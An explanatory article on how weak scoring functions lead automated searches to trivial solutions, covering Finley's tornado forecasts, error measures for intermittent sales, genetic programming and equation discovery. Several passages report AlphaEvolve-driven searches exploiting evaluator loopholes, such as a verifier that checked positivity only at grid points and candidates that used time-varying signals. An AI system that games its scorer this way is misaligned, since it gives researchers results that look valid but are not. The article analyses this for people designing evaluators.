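# Degenerate optima in automated search: how weak scores lead search and model selection to trivial solutions

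## What a search procedure maximises and when its best candidate is worthless

A degenerate optimum is a result of an automated search that scores best, or nearly best, while using little or none of the information that the search's users wanted it to capture. Examples can include a forecasting model that predicts "no storm" every day, an equation whose coefficients are all zero, or a program that exits without doing anything. The search still works correctly in such cases, because it returns the candidate with the highest score. The fault is in the score, the data or the code that computes the score from the data.

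### The search loop

A search procedure is any automatic method that generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best. For example, grid search tries every combination of a few settings, and an evolutionary algorithm makes altered copies of its better candidates and scores those in turn. A candidate is anything the search can return, such as a formula, a program, a neural network or a research method. The score, or fitness function, is a number that a computer can calculate for each candidate from a data set.

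AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is a convenient modern example because its users have described its search loop in detail. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems. The system keeps a population of programs, and a large language model writes altered versions of some of the better-scoring ones. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs each new program and gives it a numerical score, such as the number of edges in a graph the program builds. The model then alters high-scoring programs to produce the next generation.

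*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the target of such a search as

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} V(p),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of possible programs and $V$ is the evaluator's number. What the users care about, the true quality of $p$, appears nowhere in the formula, usually because nobody can compute it. If the evaluator is reliable this does no harm, and for a formal proof that a computer can check line by line it mostly is. Elsewhere the user has to build the evaluator and hope. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, reports that most of his time with AlphaEvolve went into this. The system optimises whatever the harness measures (the harness is the fixed code that runs and scores each candidate), so the meaning of a result depends on the test cases, the inputs, the penalties and the stopping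 rules. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) makes the same point more sharply: editing the evolvable part of the program changes the search strategy, while editing the harness changes the meaning of the experiment.

A fitness function is weak if candidates of little or no true quality can satisfy it. The simplest such candidates are null candidates, which ignore their input, such as a classifier that always answers "no", a model that always predicts the average, or an empty program. A degenerate optimum is a candidate whose score is at or very near the maximum the search can reach, but whose output barely depends on the information it was built to use. If the inputs carry no information about the outcome, a constant answer is correct and the search should return it. Calling a constant answer degenerate therefore requires some evidence that the inputs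 do carry such information.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

The standard example dates from the spring of 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts twice a day for 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. Each forecast called conditions in a district favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, generally over the next eight hours. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results for March to May. Finley made 2,803 forecasts. He forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He missed 23 tornadoes and correctly forecast "no tornado" 2,680 times. Finley scored himself by the percentage of forecasts that came true, which was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%.

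A forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been wrong only on the 51 occasions when one occurred, and so right 98.2% of the time. The difference from Finley's score comes entirely from his 100 tornado forecasts, since changing them all to "no tornado" loses 28 correct answers and gains 72.

A candidate can also be partly degenerate. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, notes that Finley predicted nearly twice as many tornadoes as occurred, and that he could have removed this bias by flipping a coin after each tornado forecast and keeping the forecast only on heads. This would have raised the percentage correct, even though the coin flips contain no information about the weather.

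| Forecasts | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | Percentage correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's own | 28 | 72 | 23 | 2,680 | 96.6 |
| Finley's, about half the tornado forecasts withdrawn at random | 14 | 37 | 37 | 2,715 | 97.4 |
| Never a tornado | 0 | 0 | 51 | 2,752 | 98.2 |

Finley's forecasts carried some information about tornadoes, yet the score ranked them below a rule that carried none. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, calculate that 100 tornado forecasts scattered at random over the same occasions would get fewer than two hits on average. Finley got 28, a little over 15 times that average.

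Finley's paper appeared in July 1884 and drew criticism within weeks. Ebert and Milne quote a letter in *Science* of 15 August, signed only "G.", which observed that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could forecast no tornadoes for a season and average fully 95%. In September the geologist G. K. Gilbert published a fuller reply. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints its opening, where Gilbert calls Finley's results encouraging but points out that Finley had wrongly counted forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence as equally difficult. Gilbert wrote that one could match or beat Finley "without any study of the meteorological record". The philosopher C. S. Peirce followed in November and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle in December. Like Gilbert, each proposed a replacement score that gives no credit for agreement by chance.

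The argument continued until 1893, and not everyone sided with Gilbert. Hazen, in *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, published in 1887, objected that a tornado five miles over a district boundary counted twice against the forecaster, and that nobody could assume every tornado had been reported. Finley had made a similar complaint about his own data: more than 800 reporting stations were too few for the territory. An unreported tornado turns one of Finley's hits into a false alarm and a failure of the "never" rule into a success, so gaps in the record inflate the null candidate's score. Doolittle wrote in 1888 that Finley had supplied a "much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations". The army stopped issuing tornado forecasts in 1887, though not because of the scoring dispute. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* gives the official reason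 as a belief that the predictions would do more harm than the tornadoes.

### Three causes of a worthless winner

"Never a tornado" wins because the specification itself puts a trivial candidate on top. The evaluator counts correctly, and luck plays little part. Perfect foresight would score 100% and beat it, so "never" is the exact optimum only when the search has nothing much better than Finley's forecasts to choose from, as is often the case with rare events. Georgiev and colleagues report the same problem in mathematics, where the optimiser was sometimes drawn to stable, trivial solutions that they wanted to avoid, and they addressed it with a cleverer verifier.

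More data of the same sort does not help here. Ten times as many forecasts at Finley's rates would give him 27,080 correct answers and the "never" rule 27,520. Hazen tallied Finley's forecasts for June 1885, a year later, and found 8 successes, 32 false alarms and 13 missed tornadoes. However many quiet district-days there were that month, "never" would have lost 8 correct answers and gained 32, so it would have scored higher again. Data with a different mix of days can help. If half the days had tornadoes, "never" would be right half the time and Finley's forecasts would score higher, but choosing such a set changes what the score rewards.

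Chance can also put a worthless candidate on top, even when the score has no fault. Every measured score is part quality and part luck, so a search that keeps the highest of many measured scores tends to keep a lucky one, which is called selection on noise. The Australian research centre CAWCR notes that Finley reached 100% accuracy in some districts for all three months. Anyone who picked the best of the 18 districts would have chosen one of those and might have concluded that he understood its storms especially well. But with 51 tornadoes over 18 districts, the average district saw fewer than three, and a perfect record may only mean that no tornadoes occurred there that spring. Climate could explain some of this instead of luck, and three months of data are too few to tell. More data solves the problem for a fixed list of candidates, because each candidate's measured score settles towards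 its long-run average and a candidate that ranked first by luck drops back. A search that tries many more candidates as its data grow can lose part of that gain.

The remaining cause is interference with the scoring, where a candidate benefits because the evaluator reports a different number from the one its designer intended. Bérczi ran into this in his first few runs. He wanted a ranking function, a rule that assigns a value to each stage of a geometric procedure so that the value keeps falling and the procedure must end. The rule was supposed to compute the value from the geometry, but the simulator's state also included signals that changed with time, such as a count of certain objects created so far, and early candidates used them. A rule based on such signals can produce a falling value whatever happens to the geometry. To prevent this, Bérczi restricted the inputs to a fixed list of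 features and tested that identical inputs always gave identical outputs.

One example of what Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon" involves a verifier that could accept invalid functions. The problem required a function to be positive everywhere, but the code checked only a finite set of points, so a function that dipped below zero between them could pass. Adding test cases does little against a flaw that can be exploited equally well on every case, although a finer grid of points would have reduced this one. Such a flaw is hard to distinguish from a badly specified score, since one could also say that the user asked for positivity at the grid points and got it. Evolutionary systems have produced both kinds of failure for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers, separates fitness functions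 that asked for the wrong thing from software or hardware bugs that evolution found before the programmers did.

### Training, validation and held-out data

The usual way to guard against picking a candidate that scored well by luck is to divide the data. Suppose a meteorologist has three seasons of tornado records and wants a program to find a forecasting rule. The program adjusts the details of each candidate rule on the first season, the training data, then picks the rule that does best on the second season, the validation data. The winner's validation score will usually be too high, because the program picked the rule for its high score. So the meteorologist sets aside the third season, the held-out data, and scores the winner on it once, after the choice is final. This gives an unbiased estimate of how the rule will do in similar seasons, but only if nobody uses the held-out data to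 choose a rule. A researcher who looks at the held-out score, changes the search and looks again has turned the held-out data into validation data.

Many program searches have no such division, so the headline result is measured on the same cases that guided the search. Bérczi's project is an example from a careful researcher. AlphaEvolve found a ranking function with zero violations on all 71 cases in his benchmark. He drew a general conjecture from it and then found a counterexample. He enlarged the benchmark to 100 deliberately difficult cases, including counterexamples, and a further search produced a function with zero violations on all 100. The new cases were harder, but they also guided the search, and Bérczi presents the general claims from the work as conjectures.

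Held-out data would not solve Finley's problem. "Never a tornado" scores about 98% in both training and validation, and would score about the same on a held-out season that resembled the earlier ones. New cases also don't expose a leak if the same leaky code scores them. A large drop from validation to held-out scores is good evidence of selection on noise, but the absence of a drop doesn't show whether the candidate is any good.

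### Exploits that exist and exploits that a search has found

Exploitation means gaining score through a gap between the score and true quality, and it implies no intention. Gilbert proved by arithmetic that Finley's score had such a gap. The proof did not require anyone to adopt the "never" policy, and as far as the record shows nobody did. Finley himself forecast too many tornadoes, 100 when only 51 occurred. Murphy adds that the critics of 1884 to 1893 do not seem to have discussed whether a score might influence what forecasters choose to forecast. Ebert and Milne think that accuracy does reward forecasts of "no occurrence", but they also quote Murphy as observing that forecasters of rare, severe events generally predict too many, because people regard a missed disaster as worse than a false alarm. A program that searches on accuracy alone has nothing to offset the reward for forecasting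 "no occurrence" unless someone changes the score to penalise misses more heavily.

Whether a given search would reach the exploit is an empirical question, but the coin-flip row in the table gives some reason to expect it. Withdrawing tornado forecasts at random raises accuracy on average at every step, so a program that kept each improvement would have a path of rising accuracy all the way to "never". Many exploits have no such path, and a search can also get stuck. *Evolving Local Corrections* states that program search tends either to stagnate or to exploit loopholes in the evaluator when it lacks a smooth score that rewards partial progress.

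Direct observation is stronger evidence. The clock-reading functions in Bérczi's early runs and the leaky verifier that Georgiev and colleagues describe arose in ordinary searches by people who were looking for real mathematics, not loopholes. It is much harder to say how often this happens. Bérczi ran roughly eleven experiments and mentions the problem in the first few, while Georgiev and colleagues give no count. The anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* were selected for being surprising, so they are a poor guide to frequency.

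## How rare events and small samples make a constant prediction score best

Finley would have been more accurate if he had always forecast "no tornado", because more of his tornado forecasts were wrong than right. Anyone who makes yes-or-no forecasts is more accurate than a constant "no" only if more than half of their "yes" forecasts are right.

### When a skilled forecaster loses to "never"

Let $a$ be the number of hits, $b$ the false alarms, $c$ the misses and $d$ the correct negatives, out of $n$ forecasts. The forecaster is right $a + d$ times. A rule that always answers "no" is right whenever the event fails to occur, which is $b + d$ times. The difference in accuracy is

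$$\frac{a+d}{n}-\frac{b+d}{n}=\frac{a-b}{n},$$

so the forecaster beats "never" only if hits outnumber false alarms. The sample size $n$ affects how large the difference is but not which side wins.

The condition gets harder to meet as the event gets rarer. Suppose the event occurs in a fraction $p$ of cases, and the forecaster says "yes" to a fraction $H$ of the events and a fraction $F$ of the non-events. Any forecaster with $H$ greater than $F$ has some skill. To beat "never", however, the forecaster needs

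$$\frac{H}{F}>\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If the event happens half the time, the right-hand side is 1 and any skill is enough. If it happens in one case in a hundred, the forecaster must be 99 times as likely to say "yes" before an event as before a non-event. Finley's ratio was about 21, and he needed about 54 to beat "never". With the same ratio, he would have beaten it in a place where tornadoes occurred in more than one in 22 of the cases he forecast.

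A constant prediction can score best even when the forecaster knows the exact odds. A forecaster who knows the probability of a tornado each day maximises expected accuracy by answering "yes" only when that probability exceeds one half. If the most dangerous weather pattern raises the chance from 1% to 40%, the forecaster should get the highest accuracy by answering "no" every day, even though knowing about the increased risk is very useful.

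Small samples cause a different problem, because a good forecaster can score below a constant forecast of "never" by chance. If a forecaster's warnings are right 60% of the time, there is a 32% chance that false alarms outnumber hits after five warnings, and about a 6% chance after 50. A small sample may also contain no events at all. At Finley's tornado rate, 50 forecasts drawn at random would have about a 40% chance of including no tornado. "Never" would then score 100%, so other forecasters could at best tie.

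### The best constant under absolute and squared error

Forecasts of quantities have a similar problem. Two common scores are the mean absolute error (MAE), which averages the sizes of the errors, and the mean squared error (MSE), which averages their squares. Lower is better for both.

Suppose the forecast is the same number $m$ every time. Raising $m$ by a tiny amount adds that amount to the error on every observation below $m$ and subtracts it from the error on every observation above. The change therefore pays as long as more observations lie above $m$ than below it, and it stops paying at the median. So the median minimises absolute error. For squared error,

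$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-m)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2+(\bar y-m)^2,$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean of the observations. Only the last term depends on $m$, and it vanishes when $m$ equals the mean.

The median and the mean can be far apart when most observations are zero. A product that sells 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 units over ten days has median daily sales of 0 and mean daily sales of 0.8. A forecaster who knows that all the sales will fall within a particular set of five days could forecast 1.6 units, the average for those days, on each of them and zero on the rest.

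| Forecast | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero every day | 0.80 | 3.40 |
| The mean, 0.8, every day | 1.28 | 2.76 |
| 1.6 on the five likelier days, zero on the others | 0.96 | 2.12 |

Under squared error, the informed forecast wins easily. Under absolute error, it loses to forecasting zero every day, because three of the five likelier days had no sales and the median for those days is therefore zero. To gain anything under absolute error, the forecaster would have to identify days on which a sale was more likely than not, and accuracy has the same requirement. Squared error removes that requirement but does not rule out null candidates. Forecasting 0.8 every day also ignores the input, and it will still win if the search finds nothing better.

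### Intermittent demand

Forecasters call a sales series with many zeros intermittent, and such series are common in retail. The University of Nicosia's *M5 competition*, a forecasting contest, used 42,840 series of Walmart sales data, most of them intermittent.

Stephan Kolassa, a forecasting researcher at the software company SAP, has written much of the work on how this affects model selection. Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting*, calls the MAE and two popular variants, the MASE and the wMAPE, "inherently unsuitable for count data". The MASE divides the MAE by the error that a simple forecast made on past data, and the wMAPE divides it by average demand. Neither divisor depends on the forecast being tested, so dividing changes the scores but not how the forecasts rank.

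The textbook chapter *Error measures* describes three series of sales that average 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period. The sales follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that occur at a steady rate. Forecasting zero every period gives the lowest expected mean absolute error (MAE) for all three. The same holds for any Poisson series that averages less than about 0.69, since more than half its periods have no sales.

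Percentage errors also favour low forecasts, even for quantities that are never zero. *Error measures* illustrates this with a fair die. The average roll is 3.5, and forecasting 3.5 every time gives an expected percentage error of 71%. Forecasting 3 gives 61% and forecasting 2 gives 52%. This happens because overestimating a small number can produce a very large percentage error, while underestimating produces at most 100%. When actual sales are zero, the percentage error is undefined. A "symmetric" version that divides by the average of forecast and sales avoids this, but on a day without sales it gives an error of 200% for every non-zero forecast, whether 0.01 or 1,000.

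The harm is easiest to see when the forecasts are added up. If a shop stocks 1,000 products that each sell half a unit a day on average, with Poisson variation, the MAE-best forecast for every product is zero. The total forecast is then also zero, although the shop sells about 500 units a day. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) explains that the median of a total, unlike its mean, generally differs from the sum of the individual medians. It concludes that only squared error and closely related measures make sense for forecasts that have to add up.

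*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) likewise recommends the square root of the MSE for choosing models on intermittent series, and warns that the MAE may select models that predict constant zeros. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues, 2013) argues that almost all known measures rank forecasters wrongly on such series. It proposes comparing each forecast with the mean of the process that generates the demand instead of with the demand itself. Outside a simulation, nobody knows that mean, so the user has to estimate it first.

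Minimizing squared error can also hide how likely high sales are. In the slides for a talk on his paper, *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (2016), Kolassa compares two models of demand. In both, the MAE-best forecast is 0 and the MSE-best forecast is 0.4, but the chance of selling more than three units is 0.08% in one and 2.6% in the other, about 34 times as high. A manager deciding how much stock to hold needs to know which model is right, and can't learn this from any single-number forecast. Kolassa therefore recommends forecasting the whole range of outcomes with their probabilities. He tried this on 1,000 daily sales series from each of two European retailers, but every method he showed underestimated the probability of high sales.

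Most of this is arithmetic about which forecast would win. There is less evidence on what happens when a company lets software choose. *Accuracy of intermittent demand forecasting systems in the enterprise* compares several standard forecasting methods and reports that the MASE and a scaled MAE favoured forecasts that were too low or even zero, so it proposes a new measure. The standard methods available to a company may not include a constant forecast of zero. Selection by MAE would then tend to pick a method that forecasts too low, and the manager might not notice.

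### Constant formulas in genetic programming

A search over formulas can nearly always reach a constant, because a constant is the simplest formula. Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of data, often with genetic programming. Genetic programming stores each formula as a tree whose nodes are operations, input variables and numbers. It makes new formulas by swapping branches between trees (crossover) or replacing a branch at random (mutation), and keeps the ones with lower error.

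A small example shows why constants score well early in a search. Suppose the true relation is $y = x + 10$ and the data are $x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5$, so $y$ runs from 11 to 15. The constant 13 has a mean squared error of 2. The formula $x$ has the right shape but is 10 too low everywhere, so its error is 100. Adding a number $k$ changes the error to $(10-k)^2$, which beats the constant only if $k$ is between about 8.6 and 11.4. The constant needs one node and a roughly correct number, while $x + k$ needs three nodes and a fairly accurate number. Most of the formulas a search passes through on the way to $x + k$ also score much worse than 13.

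A formula that leads early also spreads quickly. In a simple scheme, the program draws two formulas at random and lets the better one reproduce, so the leader's copies roughly double each generation at first. Ignoring mutation and chance losses, a single copy in a population of 500 would grow to more than half the population in about nine generations. By then the search may have discarded most of the formulas that contained $x$.

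Programmers can reduce this handicap by fitting the numbers separately. Genetic programming evolves the structure of the formula, and a numerical method then finds the best numbers for it. *Efficient Constant Optimization for Symbolic Regression with GPU-Accelerated Tree-Based Genetic Programming* (2026) describes this step as a frequent addition to genetic programming. In the example, any tree of the form $x + k$ would get $k = 10$ and an error of zero. A bare $x$ contains no number to fit, so it would still lose unless the program also fits a slope and offset to every formula's output, as Keijzer (2004) proposed in *Scaled Symbolic Regression*.

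Genetic programming usually produces the constant early in the search rather than as its final result. When error is the only score, long runs tend towards the opposite fault, formulas full of useless parts. Users call this bloat and often penalize formula size to prevent it.

### How penalties on complexity strengthen the pull

The simplest penalty adds a fixed amount $\lambda$ to the error for each node. In the example, the constant then scores $2 + \lambda$ and the true formula scores $3\lambda$, so the constant scores better if $\lambda$ is above 1. A smaller $\lambda$ can still hinder the search before it reaches the true formula. The near miss $x + 9$ has an error of 1 and would beat the constant without a penalty, but it scores worse than the constant once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5.

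The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on the units. If someone records $x$ and $y$ in units ten times as large, the squared errors shrink by a factor of 100 while the penalty per node stays the same. The constant then scores best for any $\lambda$ above 0.01. A setting that worked well on one data set can therefore produce only constants on another.

Many programs avoid choosing $\lambda$ by treating error and size as two separate goals. They look for formulas that no other formula beats on one goal without being worse on the other. In *Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, Liu, Virgolin and colleagues (2022) ran NSGA-II, the most popular algorithm of this type, 30 times on the standard Airfoil data set with a population of 500. Small formulas took over most of the population in the early generations. Single-node formulas stayed above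 30% of the population throughout, and the runs hardly ever found formulas with more than 20 nodes.

The rule for survival explains much of this. No formula can be smaller than one node, so only a more accurate one-node formula can displace the best one-node formula, and exact copies of it also survive. Small formulas also make poor parents. When Liu and colleagues bred from fairly accurate formulas of many sizes, the offspring of larger parents reached the top tenth for accuracy more often. The reason is fairly clear for crossover, which replaces a random branch of the parent with a branch from another formula. A one-node parent has only one branch, so the offspring keeps nothing of it.

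Earlier researchers had reported a more extreme version called population collapse, in which every member of the population becomes a copy of the same single-node formula. Some thought mutation was enough to prevent it. Liu and colleagues used mutation and still saw small formulas dominate the population, although their runs did recover, very slowly.

This is good evidence that ordinary searches tend towards trivial formulas even when nobody intends them to. It is weaker evidence about constants in particular, because a single node can also be an input variable, as in $y = x$. NSGA-II also returns formulas of different sizes, so producing many tiny ones mainly wastes computing time, and the user can still choose a larger one if the run has found it.

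### When the constant is the right answer

A constant prediction of zero is sometimes the right result, depending on what each kind of error costs. Suppose the product in the ten-day series spoils overnight. A shop that stocks none misses eight sales. A shop that stocks one unit a day saves two of those sales but throws away eight units, which is worthwhile only if a missed sale costs more than four times as much as a wasted unit. If the two cost the same, stocking nothing is the best policy, and absolute error correctly ranks it first. Gneiting (2009) argues more generally in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that an error measure can badly mislead unless it matches the forecasting task. The MAE is a reasonable fitness function for a shop where both errors cost the same, but a weak one for a shop that loses a customer every time a shelf is empty.

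The other defence concerns evidence. A formula with an extra adjustable number always fits the existing data at least as well as the constant, even if the input is pure noise. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a standard way to decide whether the improvement is large enough to take seriously. For an ordinary regression with $n$ cases it adds a charge of $\ln n$ for each fitted number. If $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the data that the input accounts for, one extra number is worth having only when

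$$n\ln(1-R^2)+\ln n<0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad R^2>1-n^{-1/n}.$$

The threshold is about 0.21 with 10 cases and about 0.045 with 100. An input that explains 10% of the variation therefore falls short with 10 cases but easily qualifies with 100.

The threshold for 10 cases is quite lenient. An input unrelated to the outcome would pass it about 19% of the time, compared with about 3% with 100 cases. A search that tries dozens of inputs on 10 cases will almost certainly find a useless one that passes, which is an argument for a stricter penalty.

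A constant can predict new cases better than a fitted slope even when the relation is real. Estimating the slope from a few cases introduces error. With $n$ cases, this error roughly cancels the benefit of including the input when the input truly accounts for $1/(n+1)$ of the variation, which is about 9% with 10 cases and 1% with 100. Below that share, the constant predicts slightly better on average.

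### Telling a shortage of data from a fault in the score

A search may therefore return a constant because it has too little data, or because its score would favour the constant with any amount of data. The quickest check is to write down a clearly useful candidate and calculate its score by hand, as with the five likelier days in the sales example. If the candidate scores below the constant, the score is at fault and a longer search will not help. The search itself is at fault if it missed a useful candidate that scores above the constant. Liu and colleagues found a search fault of this kind and changed only the rule for which formulas survive, limiting the number of each size according to how often parents of that size had produced good offspring. With the same data and the same two goals, the new version equalled or beat seven existing methods in almost all comparisons on ten data sets.

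Another check is to score the same forecasts with a measure that does not require the event to be more likely than not. Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of his others. A model with those two rates needs one more number than a model with a single rate for every day. The BIC penalty for the extra number is about 8, much smaller than the improvement in fit of about 126, so the data support Finley's distinction between days. Storms come in clusters, so the 2,803 forecasts are not independent and the true margin is smaller, but it would have to shrink enormously to change that conclusion.

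Adding data also separates the two explanations, since a constant that won only because there were too few data should lose as the BIC threshold falls towards zero. Where new data are expensive, researchers can generate artificial data containing a known relation, as strong as the weakest one they care about, and run the search on samples of different sizes. If the search finds the relation in 1,000 artificial cases but not in 10, the problem is too little data, whereas if it returns a constant both times, the problem is the score or the search method.

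Some forecast error is unavoidable, and *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging retail forecasts against the limit set by the Poisson distribution. If sales are Poisson, even someone who knows the true average for each day will have an expected squared error equal to average demand. When a constant forecast's error is near that limit, a better model could reduce it only slightly. In the ten-day series, the limit would be about 0.8, while forecasting the mean every day has an error of 2.76. The gap might mean that some days are predictably busier than others, or equally that two customers came in at random and one bought five units and the other three. In the second case, no forecaster could have done much better than the constant. The individual receipts could show which explanation is right, but ten days of totals cannot.

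## Searches for equations, representations and goals that return zero

In some searches, zero or a constant satisfies the score perfectly on every possible data set. No other solution can score better, however much data users collect, so they have to exclude the trivial one with an extra rule. A constant sales forecast doesn't need such a rule, because a better forecast will replace it once the score is right and the search finds one.

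### Equations that are true everywhere

Suppose a scientist records many points on a circle of radius 1 and wants a program to find the equation $x^2+y^2-1=0$. Mathematicians call this an implicit equation, because it relates $x$ and $y$ without giving either as a function of the other. An obvious score for a formula $f$ is its average distance from zero on the data,

$$E(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|f(x_i,y_i)|,$$

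where lower is better. The circle's formula gets $E=0$. So does $f=0$, which is true at every point in the plane and so contains no information about the circle.

Schmidt and Lipson (2010), in *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Equations*, tried a score of this kind and report that genetic programming almost immediately settled on formulas such as $x-x$. They then had the program simplify each formula and reject any that reduced to zero. Evolution produced formulas that equal zero but that the simplifier did not recognise, such as $(x-1)-(x^2-2x+1)/(x-1)$. When they rewarded formulas for being non-zero away from the data, they got formulas like $1/(1+x^2)$, which can come very close to zero over most of the data without reaching it. Their last attempt measured the distance from each data point to the formula's curve. This occasionally found the circle, but most runs got stuck on curves that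 followed only part of it, such as the left and bottom sides.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported the same problem fifteen years later in *Advancing Symbolic Discovery on Unsupervised Data*. On data from a hyperbola, a circle and the ideal gas law, ordinary genetic programming returned $0=0$, $x_1-x_1=0$ and $0=0$, respectively.

Banning zero itself achieves little, because multiplying any formula by 0.001 divides its error by 1,000. A search can therefore get arbitrarily close to a perfect score with a formula unrelated to the data. Kuang and colleagues also tested a score with a penalty designed to prevent this. For each variable, the penalty replaces the recorded values with random numbers and checks whether the formula still comes out near zero, as it would if the variable made no difference. For the circle, the search with this penalty returned $0.037(x_1-x_2^2)=0$, which uses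 both variables but has a low error because of the small multiplier.

Kuang and colleagues point out that even if a program already has the right form for the hyperbola, $C_1x_1^2-C_2x_2^2-C_3=0$, fitting the three constants with the plain score can still set them all to zero. Their own method trains a neural network on randomly generated equations, each paired with points that satisfy it. The network proposes a form for the new data, and a numerical method then fits the constants using the penalised score. Because the network is trained on real curves, it should rarely propose $x-x$. They report much better results than earlier methods, although the network will probably do best on equations like those it was trained on.

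### Excluding the zero vector

Another approach is to list the permitted terms in advance. A program calculates every term at every data point and puts the results in a matrix $\Theta$, with one column per term. It then looks for a list of coefficients $\xi$ such that

$$\Theta\xi=0.$$

For the circle, with the terms $1, x, y, x^2, y^2$, the answer is $\xi=(-1,0,0,1,1)$. The zero vector also works, and a preference for short equations favors it, because it uses no terms and the circle's equation uses three.

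Mangan, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring biological networks by sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics*, met this problem with chemical reactions in cells. In their simplest example, the concentration $x$ of a substance changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}=0.6-\frac{1.5x}{0.3+x}.$$

A list of every possible fraction would be far too long. Multiplying both sides by $0.3+x$ removes the fraction and gives $0.18-0.9x-0.3\dot{x}-x\dot{x}=0$, which uses only four terms from a list of ten.

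Their program first finds the null space of $\Theta$, which is all the vectors $\xi$ that satisfy $\Theta\xi=0$. It then searches the null space for a vector of length 1 with as few non-zero entries as possible. Fixing the length excludes the zero vector and prevents the search from gaining anything by shrinking the coefficients. The program repeats the search with different cut-offs below which a coefficient counts as zero, and the user looks for a sudden change in the error. In the example, the error drops from about 0.01 to 0.00001 when the equation has four terms, and those four are correct. In a simulated model of yeast metabolism, the program picked the right seven terms out of 3,432 candidates for one equation.

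The data in these tests came from simulations, and Mangan and colleagues left the problem of measurement noise open. With noisy data, even the true equation does not give exactly zero, so the user has to accept small errors, which many wrong equations also have.

*SINDy-PI* (Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton, 2020) excluded zero in a way that copes better with noise. The program moves one term to the other side of the equation with a coefficient of 1. If it picks $x^2$ for the circle, it looks for the best way to write $x^2$ using the other terms, and finds $x^2=1-y^2$. Setting all the other coefficients to zero would leave $x^2$ entirely unexplained. Because the correct terms aren't known beforehand, the program tries each candidate in turn. Terms that belong in the equation usually give shorter equations that fit better than those from terms that don't. On the enzyme example, this method tolerated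 over 100,000 times as much noise as the null-space method. On the hardest yeast equation, it needed about a twelfth of the data.

Kaheman and colleagues also describe a version that fits all the terms in a single calculation, $\Theta=\Theta\Xi$, where each column of $\Xi$ holds the coefficients for one term. This version has its own trivial solution, in which $\Xi$ is the identity matrix and each term is fitted only by itself. They exclude it by requiring zeros on the diagonal of $\Xi$.

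The search can still return identities. If the list contains $1$, $\sin^2 x$ and $\cos^2 x$, the program can pick $\sin^2 x$ and find that it equals $1-\cos^2 x$, which is short, exact and true of any data. For equations of motion, Kaheman and colleagues only pick terms that contain a rate of change. This rules out that identity, but if the list contains the necessary terms, the program can still find $\dot{x}\sin^2 x=\dot{x}-\dot{x}\cos^2 x$. The user has to keep such combinations off the list.

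*Scalable Sparse Regression for Model Discovery* (Golden, 2024) avoids choosing a term by dividing the error by the length of the coefficient vector, so that the search minimises $\lVert\Theta\xi\rVert/\lVert\xi\rVert$ up to a constant. Setting every coefficient to zero then gives 0/0, and multiplying all the coefficients by 0.001 does not change the ratio. However, a term whose values are tiny on the data can still score well by itself. If $x$ never exceeds 0.1, the false equation $x^4=0$ has an error of at most 0.0001. Rescaling the columns of $\Theta$ to equal length removes that advantage.

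### Conserved quantities and ratios of derivatives

A conserved quantity is a combination of variables that keeps the same value while a system moves, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum. A program could score a formula by how little its value changes during the recorded motion. Any constant would then get a perfect score, as would $\sin^2 x+\cos^2 x$.

Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson proposed a stricter test in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), which asks a formula to predict how the variables change relative to each other. If $f(x,y)$ stays constant during a small movement, the effects of the changes in $x$ and $y$ must cancel:

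$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,dx+\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,dy=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dx}{dy}=-\frac{\partial f/\partial y}{\partial f/\partial x}.$$

Here $\partial f/\partial x$ is the rate at which $f$ changes when only $x$ changes. For a point moving round a circle of radius 5, the formula $x^2+y^2$ predicts a ratio of $-4/3$ at the position $(3,4)$. The program compares this with the ratio $\Delta x/\Delta y$ measured from the data. The score is

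$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+\left|\frac{\Delta x_i}{\Delta y_i}-\frac{\delta x_i}{\delta y_i}\right|\right),$$

where $\delta x/\delta y$ is the formula's prediction and the best possible score is zero.

A constant formula gives 0/0, so it predicts nothing. The formula $4.56+1/(100+x^2)$ barely changes and would do well on the simpler test, but it predicts a ratio of zero everywhere, which is wrong for the circle. Multiplying $f$ by a small number doesn't change the ratio because the number cancels.

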